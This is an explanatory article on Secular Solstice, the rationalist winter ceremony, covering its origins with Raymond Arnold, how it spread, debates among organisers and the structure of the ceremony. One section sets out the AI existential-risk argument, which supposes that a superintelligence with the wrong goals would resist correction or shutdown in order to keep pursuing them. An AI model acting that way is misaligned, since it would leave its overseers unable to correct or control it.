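# Secular Solstice: the rationalist winter ritual and existential risk

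## What is Secular Solstice, and who celebrates it?

Secular Solstice is a yearly nonreligious winter ceremony. People gather near the longest night of the year to sing together, hear speeches, sit in the dark and sing again as the lights return. Raymond Arnold, a web developer, began it in 2011 with a party of about twenty people in a New York apartment. Groups in many cities, mostly in North America, now hold their own. The largest, in Berkeley, California, draws about 500 people. Nearly everyone involved calls it "Solstice". LessWrong's *Secular Solstice*, an entry on the website where organisers trade notes, credits Arnold with inventing the tradition and places it on or near December 21st.

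An ordinary Solstice starts cheerfully in a bright room, where speeches alternate with songs that the audience joins in singing. The mood grows sombre as someone puts out the candles or dims the lamps. According to the holiday's website, Secular Solstice, when one candle is left, a speaker usually tells a personal story about hardship and looks for good reasons to keep trying. When the last light goes out, the audience sits in what participants call the Moment of Darkness. Then the lights come back and the audience sings about the future. Seattle's organisers allowed about three hours for the event in 2025. The invitation to *2025 Boston Solstice, Dec 27* (2025) told newcomers to expect talk of death and "some social pressure to join in the singing".

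*Secular Solstice Roundup 2026* (Screwtape, 2026), a thread where organisers post their dates, divides a typical ceremony into light, night and dawn. The light section is about invention and progress, with examples such as electric heaters, grocery shops and the lightbulb. The night section, which often includes the Moment of Darkness, is about hardship, including the disease, hunger and cold that people still suffer, and "worse dangers" from science or an indifferent universe. Dawn is about what humanity could do if it succeeds. Screwtape calls this pattern only "reasonably typical", since some cities repeat the same programme every winter and others write a new one. The order from light to darkness and back, which participants call the arc, is the most stable part of the holiday.

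### The rationalist community

Most people who celebrate Solstice belong to the rationalist community or have friends who do. The community consists of people and local groups that came together in the mid-2000s around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher. Its name has little to do with the philosophical rationalism of Descartes. Between 2006 and 2009, Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on reasoning, science and AI, known as the Sequences. These became the community's shared texts, as did his novel-length fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. LessWrong began as Yudkowsky's blog and grew into the community's main forum, where members publish essays, critique one another's work in the comments and announce meetings.

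Membership in the rationalist community is informal, and even insiders have trouble saying who belongs. Members mostly share a set of habits. They try to notice how human judgement goes wrong, state how confident they are in their beliefs, and revise that confidence when they get new evidence. The Bayesian Choir, which sings at the Berkeley ceremony, is named after Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century mathematician whose theorem gives the rule for making such revisions.

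Some members thought a community with these habits was an unlikely home for candles and communal singing. In *Solstice Season 2025*, Arnold (2025) compares most of the winter ceremonies to a church service for people with different beliefs who share a commitment to seeking the truth and an excitement about human progress. Secular groups outside the community have also celebrated Solstice, including the Sunday Assembly, a network of non-religious congregations. Arnold once hoped that atheists and sceptics in general would adopt it, but concedes that it has become largely a rationalist tradition.

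### AI and the fear of extinction

The "worse dangers" in Screwtape's description are existential risks, and attention to them sets Solstice apart from other secular winter festivals. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war or an engineered plague that left no survivors would qualify. The Black Death may have killed a third of Europe's people, but it would not qualify because Europe recovered.

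Rationalists discuss advanced AI more than any other existential risk. Their argument is roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically every mental task. Such a system would pursue goals, and nobody has a reliable way to give it the ones its makers intend, partly because human values are too numerous and complicated to write down. If the system had the wrong goals, it would have a reason to resist correction, because being switched off or altered would stop it from achieving them. If it were also far more capable than the people trying to correct it, it would probably succeed, and it would have no particular reason to leave them what they need to live.

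Yudkowsky defends a strong form of this argument in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Religion News Service report *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday* summarizes the position as the claim that companies that try to build and control superintelligent AI will by default lose control of it, and that catastrophe then becomes inevitable. Many people who know the field reject this, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argues that superintelligent machines will have no intrinsic desire for self-preservation. Defenders reply that the argument doesn't need such a desire, because wanting to complete almost any task is reason enough to stay switched on. That reply seems right, but it doesn't settle the bigger disagreements about whether AI will become capable enough to overpower humanity, how fast, and whether researchers will have learned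 to control it by then. AI safety work is research, policy and advocacy meant to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe.

Rationalists often summarise their view of AI risk as p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to use the term, in a LessWrong comment in 2009, and it reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Someone with a p(doom) of 10 per cent thinks that humanity will most likely be fine, but may still regard AI as the most urgent problem. Two people's numbers are hard to compare because one may count only extinction while the other includes any permanent disaster, and many people don't specify a date.

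People in a Solstice audience hold a wide range of these estimates. Arnold (2025), in *Follow through on Bay Solstice*, guessed that fewer than a quarter of the people at that year's Berkeley ceremony were as pessimistic as its host. In *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice* (2024), Jeffrey Heninger, who attended an earlier ceremony, expects the organisers and speakers to be "significantly more doomy than the audience", and the audience to be gloomier than AI researchers or professional forecasters. Neither had polled anyone, but they agree even though one was directing a Solstice and the other was criticising the event.

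### Who comes, and who runs it

An unusual number of people at the Berkeley ceremony work on the problem they are singing about. RNS obtained a guest list for 2025 that included numerous AI researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and from two AI safety research non-profits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Redwood Research. Other guests have no connection with AI. Some guests travel a long way. Anna Tchetchetkine, a director of the Bayesian Choir who works in policy at Google, had friends coming from Paris and Berlin, and likened the time of year to "a pilgrimage season".

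Arnold, who posts on LessWrong as Raemon, grew up Catholic and later became a humanist. Arnold now works close to the centre of the community, helping to run both LessWrong and Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that is now a conference and research centre. Both belong to Lightcone Infrastructure, which states its mission for Lighthaven as "ensuring that humanity survives this century". Arnold has seriously described this work as that of a "village priest".

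Arnold has less control over Solstice than the title might suggest. No central body approves ceremonies. Local volunteers choose the songs, find the speakers and book the room, and for years Arnold left the planning of the Berkeley event to others. That event can be rather different from one year to the next. The blogger Scott Alexander ran it in 2022, Tchetchetkine was its creative lead in 2023, and Ozy Brennan led a 2024 ceremony that focused on the daily lives of people who do not expect to shape the future. In 2025 Arnold returned to host one about the possibility that AI will kill everyone.

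### Where and when

The 2025 season is the latest with a fairly full list of ceremonies. Organisers announced at least eleven winter ceremonies, most of them in the comments under *Solstice Season 2025*. The Seattle date below comes from *Seattle Secular Solstice 2025*, in which datawitch (2025) expected more than 100 people.

| Place | Date in 2025 | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, California | 6 December | Theatre with 490 seats |
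| Montreal | 13 December | Private address |
| Boyds, Maryland | 14 December | Farmhouse that hosts concerts |
| New York | 20 December | Hostel |
| Chicago | 20 December | House |
| Seattle | 20 December | Hotel |
| Austin, Texas | 21 December | Potluck and singalong |
| Kansas City, Missouri | 21 December | Arts venue and coffee shop |
| Kent, near London | 21 December | Weekend retreat |
| Moscow | 21 December | AI safety centre |
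| Boston | 27 December | Venue in Somerville |

As the dates show, organisers pick an evening near the astronomical solstice when people can come. The list leaves out countries with a looser connection to the holiday. The organisers' website mentions past ceremonies in Australia and Germany. In New Zealand, where the longest night falls in June, one enthusiast held a winter dinner party that month without the singalong. It took place close to Matariki, the Māori new year.

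Few ceremonies have been publicly listed so far for the winter of 2026. On the day Screwtape opened the new thread, 19 November, two appeared in its comments, one in New York on 19 December, at the same hostel as the year before, and one in Boston on 2 January 2027, again in Somerville. Berkeley was not listed. This does not indicate a decline, since the corresponding thread a year earlier, datawitch's *Secular Solstice Roundup 2025* (2025), listed only Boston and Seattle in a season with at least nine other ceremonies.

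The two threads differ in tone. datawitch introduced Solstice as a celebration of "humanity's light in the vast and uncaring cosmos" and left the risks ahead to the end of the night section. Screwtape mentioned triumphs and "looming disasters" together in the introduction, and described the good future as things humankind could do "if only we succeed". The difference may reflect a darker mood, or just as easily two people's taste in prose, and a few lines from each aren't enough to tell.

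Berkeley hosts by far the biggest event. In 2025, nearly 500 people filled its theatre for a ceremony with a live band and a choir of 28, and the organisers also streamed it online. Welcoming the audience in 2023, Tchetchetkine (2023), in *Introduction (Bay 2023)*, announced a record attendance and joked about the previous year, when some guests had to watch a relay from a separate space. New York's event is the second largest, but its attendance is harder to estimate. According to *2025 NYC Secular Solstice and East Coast Rationalist Megameetup* (2025), around a hundred people spend the whole weekend at the surrounding gathering, where they play games that exercise reasoning skills and give short talks on topics of their choice. The organisers also sell tickets to the ceremony alone, so its audience is presumably larger.

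### Public Solstice and smolstice

All the ceremonies in the table were open to strangers. Berkeley sold tickets on a sliding scale, for which *Berkeley Solstice Weekend* gives a suggested price of $35, while Boston asked only for a reply. Such events, at least the large ones, are called public Solstices. A smolstice (from "smol", internet slang for small) is a private one, held at home with friends or family. Arnold recommends holding one on the night of the 21st, even to people who have already been to a big ceremony. It can take place in a living room or around an outdoor fire pit, where the sunset replaces dimming the lights. At some outdoor ceremonies, people take off their coats during the Moment of Darkness to feel the cold. Hosts who do not want to plan an evening can print a ready-made singalong programme from LessWrong.

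The host of a smolstice knows every guest and can choose songs and readings to suit them. The director of a public Solstice faces hundreds of people with different estimates of p(doom), some of them there for the first time, and no choice of material will move everyone. *Follow through on Bay Solstice* says that an organiser can try to accommodate everyone fully every year, or can aim each year's ceremony at one part of the community while keeping it worthwhile for the rest. Arnold wants the second approach to be at least an option because it allows for more powerful evenings, but acknowledges that it risks the whole institution's reputation. A smolstice is a better fit for anyone who wants a ceremony made exactly for them.

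A summer counterpart is much lighter in mood. *Bay Summer Solstice 2026* (2026) invited people to a shoreline park in Richmond, California, on 20 June for picnics, capture the flag, and a procession to the sea, with singing and drums, to watch the sunset.

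## How did a party for twenty people become a holiday in many cities?

### The first night

About twenty members of New York's LessWrong meetup held the first Solstice on Friday, 16 December 2011. Arnold published an account of the evening on LessWrong four days later, under the name Raemon, and traced the idea to his family's Christmas Eve.

More than twenty people came to that party every year. They had a feast, then huddled together for hours, singing and telling stories. Arnold didn't realise how precious this was until he brought a friend, who was amazed to find people singing carols round a fire as they do in films. She left saying she'd had no idea Christmas could be so good. He saw that many people never get such an evening, and that he got only one a year. He was also uneasy about the carols' words, which he didn't believe. The carols had power because their writers believed them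 and knew their craft, and he knew of no songs as beautiful about things he did believe. Some years later, after reading the Sequences and joining the meetup, he spent a year looking for songs and stories that the whole group could sing and tell sincerely.

Arnold also modelled the order of the programme on the family party, which opened with Santa and Frosty the Snowman and gradually became more solemn, closing with "Silent Night". He replaced Santa with the monsters of H. P. Lovecraft, an American horror writer of the 1920s whose stories take place in a universe indifferent to human beings. The programme began with "It's Beginning to Look A Lot Like Fish Men", in a room full of candles, oil lamps, lasers and lava lamps. The guests put out the lights one by one as the songs grew darker, and the readings moved from Lovecraft to shortened essays from the Sequences. Later ceremonies mostly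 dropped Lovecraft but kept the move from silly to solemn.

The serious part of the evening had its own story, about Stonehenge. Arnold said that early farmers who hadn't stored enough food by midwinter would die before spring. They told stories about angry gods because they couldn't predict the weather, but the sun's movements follow rules simple enough for people to work out by watching carefully. To show how much the farmers cared about understanding the sun, Arnold described the stones they hauled: thirty of 25 tons each, moved 25 miles, and eighty of four tons each, moved more than 150 miles. He admitted that his prehistory was partly a "Just So Story". The stones do line up with the solstices, but that could be true of a temple as well as a forecasting instrument.

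The story outlived the party. *Introduction (Bay 2022)* (2022), the speech that opened that year's Bay Area ceremony, put the age of midwinter celebrations at 5,012 years, on the grounds that Arnold had said five thousand at the first Solstice and twelve years had passed since. (It was eleven.)

### From a house to a concert hall

Arnold spent all of 2012 preparing a second ceremony. Fifty people filled the house that December, some from Boston and San Francisco, and guests told him the night had helped them deal with death. The same winter, Erica Edelman put on a Solstice in Ohio with almost no help from New York. Hers was more intimate, built around affirmations of friendship, and included a wedding.

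The next March, Arnold (2013), in *Solstice/Ritual/Megameetups, 2013*, asked a mailing list who would hold a Solstice elsewhere. He offered a script that an enthusiastic host could run without musical talent, planned a summer workshop for organisers, and thought one to three new cities realistic. Many people wanted to help, but few wanted to be in charge. Nisan Stiennon hoped for a Solstice near San Francisco but couldn't lead it. Aaron Tucker would handle logistics in Boston but was less keen on the artistic side. Jeff Kaufman offered to play, sing, cook or lead contra dancing, but not to organise, though he later hosted Boston's ceremony. Only one person took on a whole event immediately, a doctoral candidate in the psychology of religion from Leipzig who had years of practice leading weddings and initiations and proposed to translate everything into German.

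After that, the holiday spread mainly through guests who went home and hosted their own. The speaker in *Opening Speech Boston2016* (2016) had attended Arnold's ceremony in 2012 and organised one the following year. The first Bay Area Solstice took place in a private home in San Francisco on 7 December 2013. Alex Altair, who attended, told RNS he knew immediately that he wanted to bring it to a public space, and he helped organise the next one at Humanist Hall in Oakland. Melbourne's rationalists had already held theirs in mid-2013, during the southern winter.

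In New York, Arnold aimed to fill an 800-seat auditorium, a goal he announced in *Winter Solstice 2013 Kickstarter* (2013), his appeal to LessWrong readers for money. About 150 people came, according to Secular Solstice, some of them driving from North Carolina and Ohio. That was three times the previous year's attendance but less than a fifth of the target.

Some sources date the holiday to 2013 because of this event. The RNS report, written in December 2014, says that Arnold put together the first Secular Solstice "last year". He had held two before it, starting in 2011, but those were gatherings in a home that almost nobody besides LessWrong readers knew about. The 2013 ceremony was the first public one, with tickets, a crowdfunding page and a title, *Brighter Than Today: A Secular Solstice*. Arnold added a little to the confusion in his September 2013 appeal, which placed the first night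 "almost three years ago", when it had been 21 months.

A second campaign, in 2014, raised $8,157 from 164 backers. According to *Solstice 2014* (2014), part of the money would let Arnold work full time for a couple of months on helping other communities run their own versions. He advised or collaborated on five ceremonies that winter and reviewed them in *State of the Solstice 2014* (2014), the source of most of that year's figures below. The Leipzig figure comes from a participant, who corrected Arnold's figure of twenty to thirteen.

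| Year | Place | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | New York, apartment | about 20 |
| 2012 | New York, house | 50 |
| 2013 | New York, first public ceremony | about 150 |
| 2014 | New York | 180 |
| 2014 | Oakland | about 130 |
| 2014 | San Diego | about 100 adults and 20 children |
| 2014 | Seattle | 50 to 60 |
| 2014 | Leipzig | 13 |
| 2016 | Berkeley | 300 planned |
| 2025 | Berkeley | nearly 500 |

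These figures are organisers' and participants' estimates, and the list has large gaps, but the overall growth is clear. The five ceremonies of 2014 drew about 500 people in total, as many as Berkeley alone draws now. New York was the larger of the two main events that year. Two years later, *2016 Bay Area Winter Solstice* (2016) invited 300 people to a hall in the centre of Berkeley, because the Bay Area event had outgrown Oakland. The number of places rose as well. Slate Star Codex's *OT90* (2017), a notice on Scott Alexander's blog, listed eight, including Columbus, Chapel Hill and Silicon Valley.

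In 2020, the first winter of the Covid-19 pandemic, organisers moved the ceremony online. Posts in LessWrong's index announce one event for the Americas and another for Europe. The Berkeley ceremony later settled at its present size, and its theatre now limits attendance, as the hall in Oakland once did.

### A holiday for atheists in general

Arnold did not plan the 800-seat concert for people who already read LessWrong. He called it "a serious stab at creating mainstream culture", and he built a separate website for it under the name Humanist Culture. He wanted sceptics, freethinkers and humanists to come, and he wanted them to leave with something. The evening was supposed to make existential risk a subject that they would seriously evaluate, and to give emotional force to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. A reception afterwards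 would introduce them to groups they could join. His original idea in March had included a second, smaller New York Solstice for LessWrong members, with more transhumanism in it. (Transhumanists think that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits.)

For a while the plan looked like it might work. Sunday Assembly and the New York Society for Ethical Culture, a long-established humanist congregation, co-sponsored the 2014 event in New York, and about half of the audience came from secular groups outside the rationalist community. San Diego's ceremony had no connection to LessWrong. Sunday Assembly and a local coalition of atheist and humanist groups ran it, with fewer songs and more stories. The RNS report, which *The Washington Post* republished, presented Solstice as a holiday for "humanists, atheists, skeptics and other freethinkers" and did not mention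 LessWrong.

Arnold thought HumanLight, an earlier December holiday for humanists, never caught on because people can celebrate it on any date with any traditions, so one HumanLight has little in common with another. He therefore let communities change almost everything about Solstice but asked them to keep the arc. This gave the holiday an identity but didn't settle how much of LessWrong it should include.

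According to *State of the Solstice 2014*, feedback on the transhumanist material was divided "even within the Less Wrong crowd", with some people inspired and others put off. Guests who had never heard of transhumanism mostly didn't mind it, and could sit through fairly direct attacks on death without noticing them. Those who were uncomfortable already knew the ideas, and either disliked them or worried about what their friends would think. One reader who had disliked those parts compared the experience to introducing a partner to one's parents, where the partner may not care about the parents' quirks but their child notices every one. The evidence is thin because, as Arnold pointed out, people with strong feelings are more likely to fill in a feedback form. If this is right, newcomers were less of an obstacle than he might have feared.

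The tone of the New York ceremony was also a problem. Arnold shared the stage there with Phil Robinson, a bandleader who had worked on secular ritual for years but was not from the rationalist community. In a parody of the 2014 ceremony, Arnold tells the audience that there is no God and everyone they love will die screaming, while Robinson asks people to turn to their neighbours and tell them they're awesome. Arnold called the parody exaggerated but "hilariously on point". For 2015 he brought in Lyz Liddell, a secular activist from Ohio, as co-host, hired professional musicians for the whole programme, and set out to translate transhumanist ideas into language that humanists would like.

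Meanwhile, Arnold was considering what would be left of Solstice if strangers did adopt it. In November 2015 he predicted that, if he succeeded, most of the holiday would be out of his control within a couple of years. He expected the simplest parts to spread best and reduced them to nine words: light, darkness, light; past, present, future; humanity, science, civilisation. He thought the candlelit story before the Moment of Darkness was most likely to survive. That alone would be worth having, he thought, but it would lose at least nine-tenths of what Solstice could offer. He also wanted to spread rationality, existential risk, the distant future, and several other themes. A reader replied that this was too much for one holiday, since Christmas and Thanksgiving have only about four themes each, and a Solstice that used every theme would leave none for later holidays.

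### The 2017 argument over humanists

By January 2017, Arnold had concluded that the New York ceremony gave rationalists, and hardly anyone else, a sense of being among their own people. Other humanists enjoyed the evening, but nothing in it was specific to them. In *Humanist vs Transhumanism. Hippies vs Techies*, Arnold (2017) asked the mailing list whether he could change that without driving the rationalists away. He named four values he associated with mainstream secular people: universal love and tolerance, sustainability, reverence for nature, and collectivism.

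The rationalists who answered mostly disliked the list. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had helped organise the food in 2012, called collectivism "essentially History's Greatest Monster" and found the talk of sustainability and nature alienating in practice. Jacob Kopczynski wrote that love is worthless if everyone gets it unconditionally. Glen Raphael, another 2012 volunteer, would usually side with economic growth when it conflicted with reverence for nature. Mark Green, on the other side, argued that rationalists who dismiss kindness have misunderstood what rationality is for. Arnold would consider the programme a success if both Mowshowitz and Green could attend and feel good about it.

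Humanists said that Solstice felt slightly off, and Mowshowitz then considered four possible reasons. It might contain too little that they recognised as their own, contain something that put them off, fail to endorse every cause on their list, or fail to condemn their political opponents. More common ground would fix the first problem and careful cutting might fix the second, though he thought the organisers had already cut about as much as they should. Satisfying either of the last two complaints would destroy what made Solstice worth sharing. When he looked for common ground, he found that the programme was already full of it. Stonehenge is sustainable, thousands of people had to cooperate to move its stones, and the songs already admired the night sky. If humanists still felt like guests, adding more common ground seemed unlikely to help.

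Arnold conceded that he had little evidence about what these people wanted. His sources were the head of the Ethical Culture society, his own parents, grandmother and sister, and a few musicians and acquaintances. After talking to Mowshowitz in person, he also revised his account of his own motives. He wanted to say *more* at Solstice about the far future and the badness of death, but he would have to address a general audience's worries about overpopulation and about old people kept alive in misery. He didn't think a ritual was an ethical place to change anyone's mind on such questions. So he used metaphors, such as stories and memories that last, but found that nobody, whatever their views, understood them as he intended.

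Rasmus Eide, who lived too far away to attend, replied that Arnold was trying to make two incompatible groups feel that a single ceremony belonged to them. Eide said Arnold would therefore have to give up on that feeling, alienate one of the groups, or hold two ceremonies. Mowshowitz agreed and regretted not having said it so plainly himself.

Eide's point seems right about the feeling of ownership, but not about attendance. People of many persuasions can enjoy the same concert, as the New York audience did. But a ceremony usually feels like one's own because of something specific that outsiders find strange or dull, and every metaphor Arnold used to spare the humanists removed some of that for the rationalists. Mowshowitz had noticed this happening, as Solstice felt less and less like a holiday to him and his friends even though most of the relevant content hadn't changed since 2012.

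Most organisers eventually chose rationalists as their audience. *Bay Area Solstice 2015* (2015) already described the audience as tending to be people who found LessWrong interesting. In 2013, when Daniel Speyer volunteered on the mailing list, the plan was still to fill a hall with humanists. New York's Solstice met in the Ethical Culture society's main auditorium from 2014 to 2017. *Registrations Open for 2024 NYC Secular Solstice* (2024) listed "rationalists from across North America" as the expected attendees and attached the ceremony to a three-day rationalist gathering. In *What is Solstice?*, Speyer (2024) defines it as "a holiday designed by and for rationalists".

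Practical reasons probably mattered as much as ideological ones. Nearly all the early hosts whose names are known came through LessWrong or Arnold's mailing list, and a volunteer who spends an autumn organising a ceremony tends to make the kind her friends want. Humanists who liked singing together could go to Sunday Assembly, which met all year round.

### Ritual, theatre or community gathering

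The Bay Area had less trouble with outsiders, but its own members disagreed about what kind of event the solstice was. In *Bay Solstice 2017* (2017), a participant who posts as PDV called that year's ceremony "a flop". PDV estimated that more than 80 per cent of the programme was repeated from the year before. The speakers were less polished, and new rules at the Berkeley hall had cut the audience to about half its 2015 size. The ceremony had also lost its candles in the move from Oakland, and PDV considered them the most important expression of the arc. Applause interrupted the ceremony after every speech and song, and some children ran laughing along the upstairs walkways.

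The review drew 102 comments. In the most useful one, the commenter argued that people disagreed about applause and children because they had different kinds of event in mind. At a theatrical performance, the audience buys tickets and claps, and nobody minds a rule against noisy children. A religious ritual needs participants who know beforehand what it means, and clapping spoils it. A community gathering has to work for the whole community, so requiring a silence that keeps parents at home defeats its purpose. The commenter thought that Solstice was in practice theatre, with a producer and a line-up of acts, but was presented as if it were the other two.

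PDV rejected the theatrical version and said that Solstice exists to affirm the community's values. One parent, who had never come because of the children, suggested offering childcare as churches do, in a room next door with a couple of trustworthy adults. PDV agreed strongly and offered to arrange it. Arnold defended some of the clapping, because in years when organisers had banned it, he had wanted to applaud wonderful songs and felt awkward sitting there. He proposed 30 to 45 solemn minutes without applause, with quick changes between performers, and clapping allowed before and after. His own complaint was that he hadn't been able to sing along enough, since he considers singing together 80 per cent of the point.

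Several people suggested splitting the event into a serious one and a welcoming one. A choir member thought the choir could sing at both if the organisers shared songs, but doubted that the community had enough volunteers for two events, because finding enough for one was already hard. The disagreement remained, partly because of this shortage.

### Is the big ceremony an advertisement?

In 2017, one commenter had decided to spend the next Solstice with five friends and one lonely stranger. Arnold approved, saying that he had created the big ceremony so that people would hold small ones, and that it had become bigger than he intended. Two years later he went further and said the New York and Bay Area celebrations were "not Solstice". He thought the real holiday took place on the night itself with close friends and family, and that the big New York event was an advertisement for it.

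Kaufman disagreed in *Big Community Solstice*, published in December 2019. He argued that the large ceremony fills the role of a church service for people who take their beliefs seriously, and that atheists have few other places to find one. He saw less need for a family Solstice, since atheists can already celebrate a family Christmas. Kaufman's relatives, some Jewish and some Quaker by background, had celebrated Christmas for generations while becoming less religious. The songs have religious words, but the day is mostly about family. Christians themselves had taken decorated trees and feasting from older festivals, so a family that finds its Christmas too religious could also change it gradually, which seemed more promising to him than starting a rival holiday.

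The natural answer is Arnold's old objection to carols, which he referred back to in the discussion. He had wanted a small holiday whose deeper content he could endorse. Kaufman's reply works for families in which nobody minds the words, but Arnold started Solstice because he did mind them.

The advertisement theory only partly fits the holiday's history. Arnold meant the first night to be small and personal. But in 2013 he wanted a mainstream audience, and neither of his announcements that year presents the concert as a way to get families celebrating at home. He may have had several aims and remembered one of them best.

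In a comment on Kaufman's post, a member of a Berlin group reported that about seventeen people had come to its seventh Solstice, and that one newcomer called it the most meaningful day of their life. The group saw itself as neither big nor small. Arnold counted it as small, which he thought meant up to around 25 people. He also softened his position, writing that people need a time with their extended community, a time with close friends, a serious ritual and some warm togetherness, and that it doesn't much matter how many events provide them.

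### Does Solstice have a true spirit?

Arnold returned to the question in December 2022, a year after arguing about it for five hours at a Solstice afterparty. People there disagreed about whether the holiday was for rationalists or for secular people in general, whether organisers should pay professional musicians, and whether a ceremony could ever end in the dark. He described the result as an uneasy truce, in which no one can change a city's Solstice much without upsetting somebody. In his new essay, he asked whether such questions have answers beyond the preferences of whoever attends. He estimated, using numbers he admitted he had made up, that Solstice is 65 per cent social consensus and 35 per cent "objective aesthetic reality".

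The 35 per cent rests on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. A Schelling point is an option that people choose independently because each expects the others to choose it. For example, two people who must meet in a city without arranging a place will do best to go somewhere that stands out, such as the main railway station. Arnold argued that the longest night is a Schelling point for holidays, since many cultures that had no contact with one another have marked it. He thought truth-seeking was another, because any society that wants to get something done must eventually deal with the world as it is. A holiday about both would therefore belong to humanity as well as to a few thousand rationalists. He added a third element, human survival and flourishing, but expected less agreement about that.

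The argument gives a decent reason to celebrate in late December and to avoid singing things one believes to be false, but it gives little guidance on other choices, such as whether to hire a band. Even the link to winter is weak in Berkeley, where, as Arnold noted, the cold season is rainy and green. He left the afterparty's questions for readers to answer, and those who tried disagreed. One could do without the speeches, while another needed them to feel anything.

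Arnold had a better case for keeping the big ceremony, one that also supports some of the advertisement theory. If everyone held only a tiny Solstice designed for themselves, hardly anyone would know what a Solstice was, and hosts would struggle to find guests. A large, well-publicised one gives hundreds of people a shared idea of the form, which they can then vary. On 20 December 2021 he had messaged a few friends proposing a private ceremony stranger than usual, and six people came. He doubted that he could have found that many ten years before.

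## What happens during the ceremony, and why in that order?

New organisers can start from an outline that Arnold published on the holiday's website, Secular Solstice. The outline fits about twenty songs and a few speeches into two hours, divided into six stages of 15 to 25 minutes. According to the site's introduction, the evening should let people face the hardest truths they know without comforting lies, and come out "stronger and excited to be human". The order matters because each stage prepares people for the next.

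### From a bright room to one candle

The ceremony opens with singing because everything after it depends on the audience joining in. The outline therefore asks for three to five upbeat, familiar songs, chosen more for being easy to sing than for fitting the theme. Short stories between the songs introduce the hardship of winter, the beginnings of astronomy and the rise of civilisation. Kaufman, who runs the music in Boston, opened with "This Little Light of Mine" in 2025. He writes in *Boston Solstice 2025 Retrospective* that an opener must make people feel that they have come to sing together. A comic song can also do this, and in 2019 he opened with one about existential risks, set to a tune everyone knew. One guest quoted in *Boston Solstice 2019 Retrospective* had not expected to enjoy a song like that.

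Newcomers also need to meet the people around them, so the outline includes a short group activity. New York's 2014 ceremony had several, matched to the mood of the evening. According to its audience survey, *Feedback*, guests began with a get-to-know-you bingo game. Later, as the songs became more serious, they looked silently at a neighbour and thought about what that person had been through. After the lights came back, they thought about times they had made a difference to ten or more people.

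After the opening songs, someone puts out about a third of the lights. The hosts stop serving alcohol, because nobody should be drunk for what follows, and the songs turn to death and injustice, and to progress in science and philosophy. Another third of the lights goes out before a reading that darkens the mood sharply. Three sombre songs follow, and the outline keeps them under twelve minutes because people can't sustain that mood for long. In some groups, the audience holds the lights. *This is a Dawn* (Nate Soares, 2014) describes that year's Bay Area ceremony, where everyone had a candle and the candles went out as the evening grew darker.

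The last song before the darkness is an echo song, which needs almost no light. Two singers holding candles sing a line at a time, and the audience repeats it. It is a quiet song about people having each other even if there is no God. Each singer then blows out a candle. In *How I run Solstice step by step* (2023), maia, who has run small ceremonies around Washington, DC, recommends echo songs because people can put down their lyric sheets and look at the leader.

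### The Moment of Darkness

Organisers differ over how much hope to put into the story told by the light of the last candle. In Arnold's outline, the story should offer a way out of the darkness, while maia usually picks something particularly depressing and saves the hopeful speeches for afterwards. In 2020, maia chose a translated Twitter thread by a doctor in an Italian town overrun by Covid.

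The speaker then blows out the candle. Until now people have followed a programme of singing and listening, but in the dark they have nothing to do except think. The outline allows a minute for this, and some organisers allow longer.

*The Meditation on Winter* is one speech written to lead people into this part of the evening. The speaker says that about seven people die with every breath you take. (This is roughly right, since about two people die each second and a resting adult takes a breath about every four seconds.) The speaker then says that grieving for all of them would be impossible and unhealthy, but that it is worth trying to feel the full weight of their deaths once a year. The audience takes seven deep breaths together, the candle goes out, and people think about whatever they need to.

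At the 2019 Bay Area ceremony, the creative director, mingyuan, asked people to think of someone they had lost, then left them in complete darkness for two minutes. She reports in *Bay Solstice 2019 Retrospective* that the moment failed for many guests because nobody close to them had ever died. Others found it horrifying and had to distract themselves. She had taken the words from a private Solstice in Madison, where they had worked very well. She would now encourage people to stay with whatever they were feeling.

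### Bringing back the light

The audience comes out of the darkness singing "Brighter Than Today", which Arnold wrote for this moment. It is the only song that Boston sings every year. In 2022 Kaufman had someone strike a match on the words "spark of light and flame", and the flame spread from candle to candle as people sang. He writes in *Boston Solstice 2022 Retrospective* (2022) that he loved the effect, but he also turned up the electric lights during the song, so the room spent very little time in candlelight. For the next time, he planned to begin the second half by candlelight, put the candles out as the songs grew darker, and then relight them.

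The shape of the candles affects how easily people can pass a flame. Arnold spent several years and about $250 learning this. It is difficult to pass a flame from a wide candle and practically impossible to pass one from a candle in a jar. In *On not screwing up ritual candles*, he recommends long, slow-burning tapers in holders that catch the wax.

After the turn, the outline has three to six songs about the modern world and a final reading about the future and the cosmos. Then everyone eats, drinks and talks at an afterparty. In Boston's 2025 programme, all twelve readings came before "Brighter Than Today", and people sang eight songs in a row after the last reading.

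Not every ceremony has followed this order. maia remembers a couple of Bay Area Solstices that were mostly triumphant, with a short sad passage near the beginning. maia also once held a Solstice outdoors, where the light dimmed as the sun set. After the Moment of Darkness, the group walked to a place where they could see the city lights and sang "Brighter Than Today." This "did not have quite the effect intended" and led to one casualty. maia still thinks it could work, but advises watching out for tree branches.

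### Designing a tradition in a few months

In *Designing Ritual*, published in January 2012, Arnold explained how he had put together the first ceremony. Most rituals develop slowly, as families copy and change them. He wanted his to feel old immediately, which he compared to building a ruin instead of a clean room. He gave six pieces of advice to anyone attempting the same.

Arnold mainly wanted an intense experience for himself, of a kind he had only had in pieces, from singing with others, belonging to a group and reading prose that moved him. He hoped it would inspire him to become a better person, and he wanted his friends to enjoy themselves. He had also always wanted to hold a Lovecraft carolling party, and had to keep that idea from taking over the event.

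He thought the most important point was to **build on the familiar**. He drew on the Sequences for content the group already cared about, and on religion for a structure almost everyone would recognise. He based the overall shape on his family's Christmas Eve, and learned how to put stories alongside songs from the Catholic Mass and the Seder, the ritual meal at Passover. Many members of the New York group were Jewish by background, and a Seder they had held that spring suggested a Hanukkah in reverse, with lights going out instead of being added.

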